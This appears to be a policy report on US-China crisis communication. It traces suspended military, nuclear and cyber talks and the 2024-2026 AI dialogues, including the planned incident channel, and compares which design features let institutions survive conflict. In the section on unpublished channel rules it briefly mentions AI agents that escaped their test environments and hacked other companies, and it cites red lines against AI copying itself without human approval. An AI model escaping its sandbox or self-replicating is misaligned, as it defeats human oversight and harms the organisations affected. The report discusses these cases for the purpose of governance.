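On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called it a mistake caused by faulty maps. President Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, who did not speak to him for a week. China also suspended military exchanges. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese air base, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American diplomats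 in Beijing spent hours looking for a senior official who would talk to them. China released the crew after the American ambassador delivered a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call about the balloon, even though a dedicated telephone link had connected the American and Chinese militaries for 15 years. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI policy, fears that a line for AI incidents could go unused in the same way.

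When the Soviet Union used the hotline in 1967, neither superpower had attacked the other. China refused American calls after Chinese citizens had died in 1999 and 2001, and after American forces had shot down a Chinese aircraft in 2023. The Americans wanted to explain themselves quickly, but a Chinese leader who took the call might have looked too ready to accept the explanation.

### What China suspended in 2022 and when it came back

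After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China stopped talks in eight areas, including climate change and drug trafficking as well as the military and legal matters already described. The talks resumed at different times.

| Talks | Resumed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | November 2022, when the two presidents met in Bali | 3 months |
| Defence policy | January 2024 | 17 months |
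| Drug trafficking | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Regional military commanders | September 2024, by video call | 25 months |

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to restore the military talks, but some of the restored links soon broke again. In July 2024 China halted nuclear arms control talks, after just one round, over American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that China's defence minister declined a meeting with his American counterpart that November, the first such break in a year. Officers from the two militaries still held their yearly meeting on safety at sea that month, so China's protest was much narrower than in 2022.

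### Is suspension a signal, and do safety rules invite risk?

American officials and scholars often explain this record by two Chinese beliefs. One is that suspending talks shows how seriously China takes an offence, while continuing them would suggest that it could tolerate what the Americans had done. The other is that safety rules make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate near China. The usual comparison is with a driver who speeds because he is wearing a seat belt. If China believes this, it may prefer the Americans to worry about an accident, because the worry might keep them away.

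The first claim fits the evidence well. China mostly restored the talks after meetings between the presidents, not after any change in the danger at sea. In 2022 it left the military telephone link in place and did not suspend trade. But other governments also put off meetings for political reasons. The US Navy wanted to postpone its 1980 review with the Soviets in protest, and the American secretary of state put off a trip to Beijing over the balloon.

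Signalling does not explain every unanswered call. Gottemoeller, who was the chief American negotiator of New START, and Zhukov describe a Chinese government unused to routine communications that its leaders do not constantly oversee. In the first hours of a crisis, an officer may not answer because nobody has told him what to say. This would explain the hours of unanswered calls in April 2001 better than a deliberate protest would. It cannot explain why China's defence minister still refused to meet his American counterpart in June 2023, four months after the balloon, because his government had had plenty of time to decide by then.

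China does take part in routine military exchanges. Under 1996 and 1997 agreements with Russia and three Central Asian states, it exchanges data every year on forces near their shared borders and accepts inspections. It also exchanges notices of missile launches with Russia. China has accepted such rules where both sides keep troops along a border and the neighbours have agreed to limit the forces near it.

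The limits on forces near the border help test the seat-belt argument. The Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, said in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. He was objecting to the American presence, which safety rules assume will continue. The Incidents at Sea agreement, for example, has a rule for surveillance ships, and it did not end American patrols near the Soviet coast, as the Harlan County's voyage shows. The Chinese worry is sound on the narrow point that such rules leave the patrols in place.

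The evidence does not support the claim that rules make sailors and pilots more reckless. According to Lehman, the reviews led both navies to drop dangerous habits. American patrols near China continued while the maritime talks were suspended, so the suspension did not keep the Americans away. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. That period began almost a year before the suspension, so the lack of talks cannot have been the main cause. American officials reported fewer interceptions after the presidents met in California, which suggests orders from the top mattered more than the rules.

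The Soviet navy operated near American and allied coasts, so it could expect something in return for good behaviour. Chinese ships rarely faced American forces far from home, but Chinese warships have begun to appear off Alaska. If they go there regularly, China will have more use for rules that protect visiting ships.

### The nuclear laboratories and the Cox Report

In 1994 scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories began to work with their Chinese counterparts, including staff of the academy that designs China's warheads. They worked on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on verifying arms control agreements. They shared general techniques but not weapon designs. In 1998 they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing.

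The exchange ended in 1999. That May, a US House committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, published a report accusing China of stealing design information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, a small and powerful warhead for submarine missiles. The report also warned that China used contacts between scientists to collect secrets. It came out less than three weeks after the bombing of the Chinese embassy, when neither government could easily defend friendly visits between weapons scientists.

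The spying accusations had some basis. American intelligence agencies had concluded that spying had given China classified information and had probably sped up its weapons programme. They also said China had drawn on open publications and its own research, and they could not tell how much each source had contributed. Scholars convened at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions. The government's best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, spent nine months in jail awaiting trial on 59 charges. He pleaded guilty to one, mishandling defence information, and the judge apologised to him.

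Little of this concerned the exchange itself. The suspected loss of the W-88 information dates from before 1994, when the joint work on locks and inventories began, so that work cannot have caused it. A similar American programme with Russian weapons laboratories, which also began in 1994, lasted until 2005. The Chinese programme ended because the accusation involved the same country and the same laboratories. Its scientists could show they had followed the rules on what to share, but that did not clear their colleagues of suspicion.

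China and the United States later resumed cooperation on nuclear security through a less sensitive partner. In 2016 they opened a training centre in Beijing that deals with civilian nuclear material and does not involve the weapons laboratories.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. At a summit in Washington in September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying on governments, which both intended to continue. They also set up regular talks between ministers on cybercrime and a hotline for cases where one side thought the other was slow to help.

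Chinese hacking of foreign companies did fall. The American security firm FireEye counted about 60 intrusions a month by Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016. But the decline began in 2014, before the pledge, so the criminal charges or a reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain part of it. In late 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China had broken the agreement, and American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers that December.

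Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because each government would have had to trust the other's judgement about what a hacker intended. A theft from an aircraft engine maker might serve an air force, a state airline or both. The Incidents at Sea agreement avoids this problem because officers can compare photographs and radar tracks to see how close two ships came, without having to agree on why.

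### The memorandum of September 2026

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed that their militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement after the eight numbered results, alongside the search for the remains of missing American servicemen. ABC News noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. Before the visit, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the two sides were discussing better communication channels.

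American and Chinese officers and officials have met often since relations improved. American officials had argued for more military contacts at the annual defence policy talks in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. On 2 and 3 November 2026, a working group on crisis communication met in Washington and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The group first met in October 2020. The Pentagon calls the meetings annual, but China's defence ministry counted this one as only the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). A Pentagon principal director and a Chinese senior colonel led the two sides, and officials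 of that rank can work out procedures but cannot promise that a minister will take a call.

This time the delay may be on the American side. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profil, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that talks on the memorandum were moving slowly because of disagreements inside the US administration. The negotiators had hoped to finish around the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), published the day after the summit, describes the week's military contacts in detail, including the yearly review of safety at sea in Shanghai, but mentions no signed memorandum.

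Russia joined the United States and China in Shenzhen, where Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms among the three countries and the leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They did not say when the dialogue would happen or who would take part. China had broken off its nuclear talks with the United States over Taiwan only two years earlier.

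## Official US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The talks ended after one round, as did the nuclear talks that China broke off that year, but neither government announced a suspension of the AI talks. In 2026 the two presidents agreed to restart them.

### One meeting in Geneva

At their summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and restored military contacts between their countries. The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two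 sides set no date for a second round.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It was narrow, and both sides gave up little by making it, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine make that decision.

The reasons for the long gap are partly inferred. Kimmel writes that past US-China talks turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or broke down over unrelated issues, and the Geneva talks fit the first pattern. The change of president in January 2025 probably mattered more. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of taking office, and a few weeks later the United States refused to sign an AI declaration at a summit in Paris, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay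 by the researcher Yaqi Li. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China supported international oversight.

In 2025 the American government seems to have lost interest in the purpose of the AI talks. This does not look like linkage, as when China suspended talks in 2022 to punish the United States. A new president could likewise lose interest in the channel agreed in 2026, even without a crisis.

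### Starting again through the trade negotiators

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Relations were tense despite the visit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Kratsios had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The State Department had also sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

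In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument suits an American audience but not a Chinese one. Just as Iran fears that inspectors would help its enemies find targets, a Chinese official might wonder why China should describe its weak points to a rival.

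The two sides made little visible progress until 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to the United States. That day, economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the meetings in New York, which also covered sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials had already met in Geneva, so it was the first only under that arrangement.

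The AI talks had passed from diplomats and security officials to trade negotiators. This may help the talks survive disputes. When China suspended talks with the US on other subjects in 2022, it left trade alone, probably because it had too much to lose there. The trade teams also meet often and have business to finish, unlike the Geneva delegations. But they also negotiate over chips and tariffs, so a dispute over either could spread to the AI talks faster than if different people ran them.

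### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its list of the summit's results late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, reprinted the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
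| Status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Exchanging views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | An agreement to establish one for "SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and proposed replacing it. Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but the English version of China's list that its foreign ministry published uses "AI" throughout. China also used "AI" in its account of the presidents' next meeting, in November. Either China had not agreed to the change, or it did not think the agreement covered its own documents.

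Researchers have long used "superintelligence" (SI) for systems far more capable than people, and in that sense an accident with an ordinary model would not be an SI incident. The White House plainly means something broader, so officials who wanted to use the channel could still do so, but an official who preferred not to answer could use the word as a pretext.

Both texts also give the channel only one sentence, and "exchanging views" commits nobody to anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, that the presidents had ended their summit without a formal AI agreement. They argued that the two governments needed to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs,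 but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What neither government has made public

By early December, neither government had published the channel's rules, including what triggers an alert, who staffs the line, and what the side that receives an alert must do.

The first gap is wide because AI incidents vary widely. Kimmel mentions AI agents that escaped their test environments and hacked other companies, and violent extremists who used AI to plan attacks. The American government might have to warn China as soon as an agent escaped, or only if the agent reached a Chinese network. If someone stole an American model and anyone could now run it, the government might have to warn China or might leave the matter to its own police.

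Bessent gave the fullest public account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said a direct line would let each government warn the other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not explain what would count as serious. He also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither text from September mentions testing, so this was an American expectation, not a published joint commitment.

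The staffing is just as unclear. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). The companies whose models might cause an incident may not know which department that is, though American officials presumably do.

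The texts also do not require the receiving side to reply, keep the information confidential, or refrain from using it against the sender. A company that had lost control of a model might hesitate to tell its own government if the information could reach a rival government and lead to sanctions or a lawsuit.

Ten weeks after the September summit, the AI channel had no public design, though governments often keep crisis procedures secret and the two sides may have agreed on more than they have published. By contrast, the hotline between Washington and Moscow was working ten weeks after the two governments signed its memorandum, which included an annex setting out the route of the cables and the equipment at each end.

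### Chips, theft and global rules

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The United States had already signed a deal on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the deal on 16 November, Mao objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groups, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). She added that the two governments were still in contact about the summit. The chief executive of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had just resigned amid spying allegations that China's foreign ministry called groundless.

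The summit went ahead anyway, which is some evidence that the AI talks can continue alongside the dispute over chips. It is only weak evidence that they would survive a real crisis, because both presidents wanted this meeting to succeed. Xi was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum that week, and tariff cuts worth billions of dollars to each side were still unfinished.

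The two governments also want different things from the talks. On 28 September Guo said that China would continue its AI dialogue with the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump rejects global rules, and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails even at home because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An alert line can work despite this disagreement, just as the American and Soviet navies ran their yearly reviews without agreeing on who should patrol where. But the disagreement will make it harder for the dialogue to lead to common rules for developers.

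Bessent switches between the two roles. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, he called for American companies to keep their lead, which he described as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. If one of those attacks became an emergency, the official who had done most to set up the channel would already have publicly blamed Chinese technology.

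### Shenzhen and the promised November session

The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel.

It is unclear whether the exchange both governments had promised for November took place. Neither the Chinese account nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a separate session on AI, although Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. By contrast, China's commerce ministry quickly announced that the Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness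 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The lack of an announcement does not prove that no session took place, because the commerce ministry disclosed September's AI session only afterwards, in a routine briefing. Both governments may also count the presidents' conversation as the dialogue, since "exchanging views" could cover it. If there was no session and they do not count that conversation, they missed the only date they had set for the dialogue.

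In his interview, Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He then described the agreement more narrowly, as a ban on letting AI act on its own in major military actions. The first version would cover a drone that picks its own targets, while the second might cover little more than the start of a war.

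China's account of the meeting confirms neither version. Xi's remark about human control is about AI in general and does not mention the military. Bessent may have reported a real exchange that China chose not to publish, or he may have turned a general remark into a specific one. The US and China can hold each other to the narrower 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons because both included it in their accounts, but for now nobody can hold them to the wider one.

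Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) said the American hosts had cut back the summit's agenda and treated it as a backdrop for this meeting. The presidents are expected to finish the tariff cuts, which cover about $30 billion of imports in each direction, and to decide the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The expiry date forces the two governments to make a decision on trade, as the yearly cod quota does for Norway and Russia on fishing. Reports of the agenda mention no decision on AI, and the AI dialogue has had no public deadline since November passed.

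### Unofficial talks and a shared glossary

Experts from the two countries kept holding unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track II, while their governments were not meeting. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described a network of these talks at universities and think tanks. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, counts 12 of them between China and the West.

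The American think tank Brookings and China's Tsinghua University began one of the longest-running US-China dialogues on AI in October 2019. According to China Focus, they have held 12 rounds, continuing through the pandemic, the 2022 Taiwan crisis and two changes of American president. In August 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side, and they updated it in January 2026.

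The glossary lets each country see what the other means by a term without requiring either to change its definitions. Kimmel illustrates why this is useful with Xi's July 2026 call for "secure and controllable" AI, a phrase that can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. Negotiators could agree on the phrase without noticing that they meant different things. The two governments have not settled on one name for AI itself, which suggests that they still have some work to do on terminology.

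Leading scientists have met separately from the official talks in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have held five sessions since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction.

Li argues, probably rightly, that this work survived because it did not depend on official sponsorship. For example, private foundations pay for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Linkage also helps explain why it survived, since China could not have hurt the American government much by stopping meetings that the American government did not organise. But Chinese institutions with close ties to the state take part in this research, so it probably continues only as long as the Chinese government tolerates it.

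This distance from power also limits what the unofficial talks can do. Li notes that there is no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the work of the American standards agency, and an expert at Tsinghua has no authority to order a server shut down. Li also wrote that the two governments had built no framework for cooperating on AI and might not do so under Trump. They announced one in 2026, but there is no public evidence that the unofficial talks led to it.

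### What former negotiators expect

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked thirteen experts which AI topics official talks could handle. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Barack Obama, Trump or Biden, and six worked on unofficial AI safety talks. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5, first for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and then for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

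Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but on nearly every topic the Track II group was more hopeful that it could work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility. These were nuclear risk, where Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software, which both countries rely on.

On feasibility and value combined, four topics did best:

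- the risk that AI helps people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from groups other than states
- nuclear risk

Kimmel explains the first three by pointing out that experts can discuss them technically and that the two governments' interests mostly match. For example, neither wants a terrorist to make a virus.

The survey is too small to rank topics with any confidence. If one of the seven former officials changed a score by two points, the group's average would move by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale, enough to reorder topics with similar scores. The participants were Kimmel's contacts, plus some referrals for the Track II group. The officials were all American, so they could judge how Chinese negotiators had behaved in the past, but not what the Chinese government wants now. The gap between the groups is more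 believable than any single score because it appeared on almost every topic. It may still reflect the participants' backgrounds, since people who give their time to unofficial talks are likely to believe in them, and people who have watched official talks fail are likely to expect more failures.

Kimmel also takes seriously the view of American hawks that China gives up little in talks and uses them to delay. Kimmel adds that either government may want talks without results, to fill out a summit's list of achievements, look responsible or hold off binding rules. The sparse September texts are consistent with this suspicion, though early agreements between rivals are often sparse.

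Kimmel responds to the hawks by proposing to keep disputes such as export controls in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them, and to use the AI talks for risks that threaten both countries. The governments have since made the AI dialogue part of the economic talks, so keeping the subjects apart will depend on Bessent and He, who have to negotiate both.

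## Which design features explain survival

American and Chinese officials have not published a design for the AI incident channel, so they can presumably still copy features that helped older bodies last. The table compares those bodies. It lists the American warning lines to Moscow and Beijing separately because they have fared differently. It also includes the Norwegian-Russian fisheries commission, which kept working while Norway stayed away from the Arctic Council. The table omits the AI talks because no crisis has tested them.

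| Body and what it shares | Relations between the rivals | Cost of leaving | What it can do to a member | Law that binds it | What it reveals | Survival in law / routine work / crisis use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPE NCC: a list of internet addresses | Russia and Ukraine at war | High, since rival lists would clash | Freeze registrations, but not cut off traffic | Dutch and EU law | Who holds which addresses | Yes / mostly / mostly |
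| Safeguards in Iran: checks on nuclear material | Iran under attack | Low, except at Bushehr | Report it to the Security Council | Treaty, with immunities in Austria | Where uranium is, and how much | Yes / one site / no |
| Zaporizhzhia monitors: observation and repair truces | Russia and Ukraine at war | High, because of the risk of an accident | Very little | Consent of both governments | State of the pumps and power lines | Yes / yes, with limits / yes |
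| Antarctic Treaty in 1982: rules for a continent | Argentina and Britain at war | Loss of a vote and of frozen claims | Inspect its stations | The treaty | What stations contain | Yes / yes / yes |
| Arctic Council: research and advice | Deep dispute | Low | Nothing | A political declaration | Data on climate and pollution | Yes / partly / no |
| Fisheries commission: cod quotas | Deep dispute | High, since the stock would suffer | Nothing | Treaties of 1975 and 1976 | Stocks and catches | Yes / mostly / yes |
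| International Space Station: a machine | Deep dispute | High, because of the crew | Nothing | 1998 agreement, plus an exemption from US export controls | Condition of the station | Yes / yes / yes |
| US-Russian lines: notices and naval reviews | Cold War, then deep dispute | Loss of launch warnings | Nothing | Several separate agreements | Times and areas of launches, ships' conduct | Yes / mostly / sometimes |
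| US-Chinese military links: calls and meetings | Repeated crises | Low | Nothing | Agreements of 1998 and 2008 | Whatever each side chooses to tell | Yes / on and off / no |

People who try to explain why such bodies last usually point to one or more of eight features. Ranked from the strongest evidence to the weakest, they are:

1. mutual dependence
2. little information of military use
3. no power to punish a member
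4. a written agreement that sets the main dispute aside
5. a protected legal position
6. fixed and routine messages
7. a narrow task
8. direct contact between practitioners

The ranking gives most weight to cases in which a government kept one arrangement with a rival and dropped another at about the same time. The government's hostility to the rival was the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. Statistical studies of hundreds of organisations get less weight because they mostly record whether an organisation still exists.

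### Mutual dependence

Three comparisons support mutual dependence as an explanation for survival. In 2022 Norway boycotted the Arctic Council but kept setting cod quotas with Russia. European governments ended the ExoMars rover project with Russia, but their astronauts continued to live with Russians on the International Space Station. Iran let inspectors back into the Bushehr power plant, which needs Russian fuel, but kept them out of the enrichment plants it had built to avoid depending on other countries. In each case, governments kept the arrangement whose loss would have been damaging.

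Some bodies have lasted without their members depending much on each other, as the Cospas-Sarsat satellite rescue program did. The partners on the space station drew closer even as the United States came to need Russia less. Dependence seems to make survival much more likely, but it isn't essential if cooperation requires little and embarrasses nobody. Dependence also doesn't stop the fighting, as the attacks on Zaporizhzhia's power lines show.

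### Information of military use

Governments close off the parts of a shared institution that could help an enemy. At the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, IAEA monitors are allowed to inspect pumps and generators but not the halls where they have reported soldiers.

*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) gives an older example. The European Commission for the Danube had kept the river open to shipping since 1856. Nazi Germany declared the commission dissolved in August 1940 and noted that the Allies had lost "a valuable source of information" about the region's economy.

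Sharing harmless information does not protect an institution, however. Joint programmes to measure Siberian permafrost ended almost immediately in 2022, although the measurements have no obvious military value. Russia promised in 2023 to keep sending the United States notices of missile launches, which are plainly military, because it wanted the American notices in return.

Dependence ranks first because Russian fuel probably explains inspectors' access to Bushehr better than secrecy does. The two explanations are hard to separate in Iran, because inspectors also learn little at Bushehr that would help an attacker. But the same is true of the Tehran Research Reactor, and Iran has kept them out of it since February 2026.

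### Power to punish

When a body can expel or condemn a member, the member's opponents will be tempted to use that power in a crisis. Russia left the marine science council ICES after being suspended, but it is still a member of the Antarctic bodies and the Arctic Council, where the consensus rule protects it. Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day the IAEA's Board voted against Iran.

Staff have sometimes refused to let members use a technical body to punish another country. In 1963 newly independent African states asked the International Bureau of Education, which ran a yearly conference on schooling, to exclude Portugal over its colonial policies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that the directors refused because the bureau was technical and universal, and said other organisations could act against Portugal instead. The RIPE NCC made much the same argument to Ukraine in 2022.

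Von Borzyskowski and a co-author studied withdrawals from 532 organisations and found that they do not generally end an organisation, although a founding member's exit can hasten its end. But a body that exists to connect rivals fails at that purpose once one of them leaves, even if the remaining members keep it running for decades.

An institution's lack of power to punish keeps rivals as members but gives them no reason to participate. The Arctic Council and the telephone link between the American and Chinese militaries cannot punish anyone, yet governments stopped using both. Some tasks also require the power to punish. If the IAEA's Board could not report a state to the Security Council, a government hiding uranium would have less to fear from inspectors.

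### A dispute set aside in writing

Antarctica provides the best evidence for this feature, because Britain and Argentina fought over islands just outside the Antarctic Treaty area but left each other's stations inside it alone.

Other written promises have been less effective. The Arctic Council's rule against discussing military matters did not prevent the 2022 boycott, and the RIPE NCC must comply with EU sanctions law despite its promise of neutrality.

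The wording may explain the difference. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes the legal advantage of seizing a rival's station, so a government gains less by breaking the peace. The other two texts did not change anyone's incentives. Norway and Russia's agreement to split the cod equally works more like Article IV, since neither has to fight for its share each year. Still, only one war has tested Article IV, in a place where neither side had much to gain by fighting.

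### Legal protection and fixed messages

The United States and Russia notify each other of missile launches under an agreement separate from New START, so Russia's suspension of that treaty did not cancel the notices. That made it easy for Russia to keep sending them, but doing so was still a political decision, since Russia at first said it had ended every kind of notice.

A treaty gives less protection to a body that governments can do without. The Arctic states' binding 2017 agreement on scientific cooperation did not keep Russian stations in Western research networks. In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 and found no effect on survival from flexible treaty terms, such as rules for withdrawing or amending the text, although negotiators often work hard on such clauses to prepare for shocks.

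Legal protection is more useful against unintended side effects, such as the backlog of sanctions checks at the RIPE NCC. But governments tend to write exemptions for bodies they already want to keep, as the United States did for the space station, so an exemption is partly a sign that the government depends on the body.

Duty officers can send fixed-format messages without asking a minister. Such messages might have helped after the 2001 collision near Hainan. But Russia stopped its routine notices about the location of its weapons as soon as it suspended New START, so a routine format evidently does not restrain a government that has decided to stop. It can help when leaders have not yet decided anything, though no known crisis between Washington and Beijing has tested this.

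### Narrow tasks and contact between practitioners

The repair truces at Zaporizhzhia are the best evidence that a narrow task helps cooperation survive conflict, because neither army gives up much by agreeing to a truce for repairs. But the sixth truce was too narrow, since it covered the broken cables and not the damaged substation that the power line also needed.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni tested narrowness by counting the policy areas in each organisation's mandate. Between 1939 and 1949, surviving organisations averaged 1.96 areas and those that died averaged 1.89, almost no difference. Whether an organisation was technical mattered more. During the First World War and its aftermath, 46 percent of non-technical organisations died, compared with 11 percent of technical ones. The figures for 1939 to 1949 were 38 and 16 percent.

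Technical bodies lost this advantage in two other periods. During the Great Depression they ended slightly more often than other bodies, perhaps because money ran out. Between 1956 and 1967, 19 percent of each group ended. Several of the technical bodies that ended in those years had brought colonial powers together with their former colonies, and the former colonies may have seen them as tools of foreign influence. A technical subject therefore offers less protection when one side thinks the other controls the work.

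Contact between practitioners is the hardest feature to test, because practitioners keep meeting wherever an institution keeps working, whether or not the contact helps it survive. Norwegian and Russian marine scientists soon rebuilt their cooperation after the ICES suspension, but they also had a quota to prepare, which may have been the reason. Personal ties did not keep the permafrost programmes going, or the exchange between American and Chinese weapons scientists after the Cox Report.

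### Four theories and the cases that fit them

David Mitrany, the founder of functionalism in international relations, argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that states should build international bodies around particular needs, such as transport or health, and let cooperation spread from there. The record of technical bodies in the world wars, the distress beacons and the cod quotas all support the first half of his argument.

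There is much less evidence that cooperation spreads. Running a space station together did not stop Russia from endangering the crew with a weapons test in 2021, and cooperating with Russia on fish did not bring Norway's ministers back to meetings with Russia at the Arctic Council. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a critical rereading of Mitrany's work, argues that he put too much faith in common needs and ended up suggesting that experts could resolve political conflicts by debate.

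Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), offered a less hopeful reason for cooperation. He assumed that governments are selfish and argued that they still benefit from institutions, which make agreements easier to reach and other governments more predictable. Because institutions are hard to create, members may sensibly keep one that works badly. The Pentagon lawyer who saved the naval review in 1980 reasoned this way when he warned that the Soviets might use a postponement to demand a new negotiation. The Arctic Council's partial return also fits Keohane's argument.

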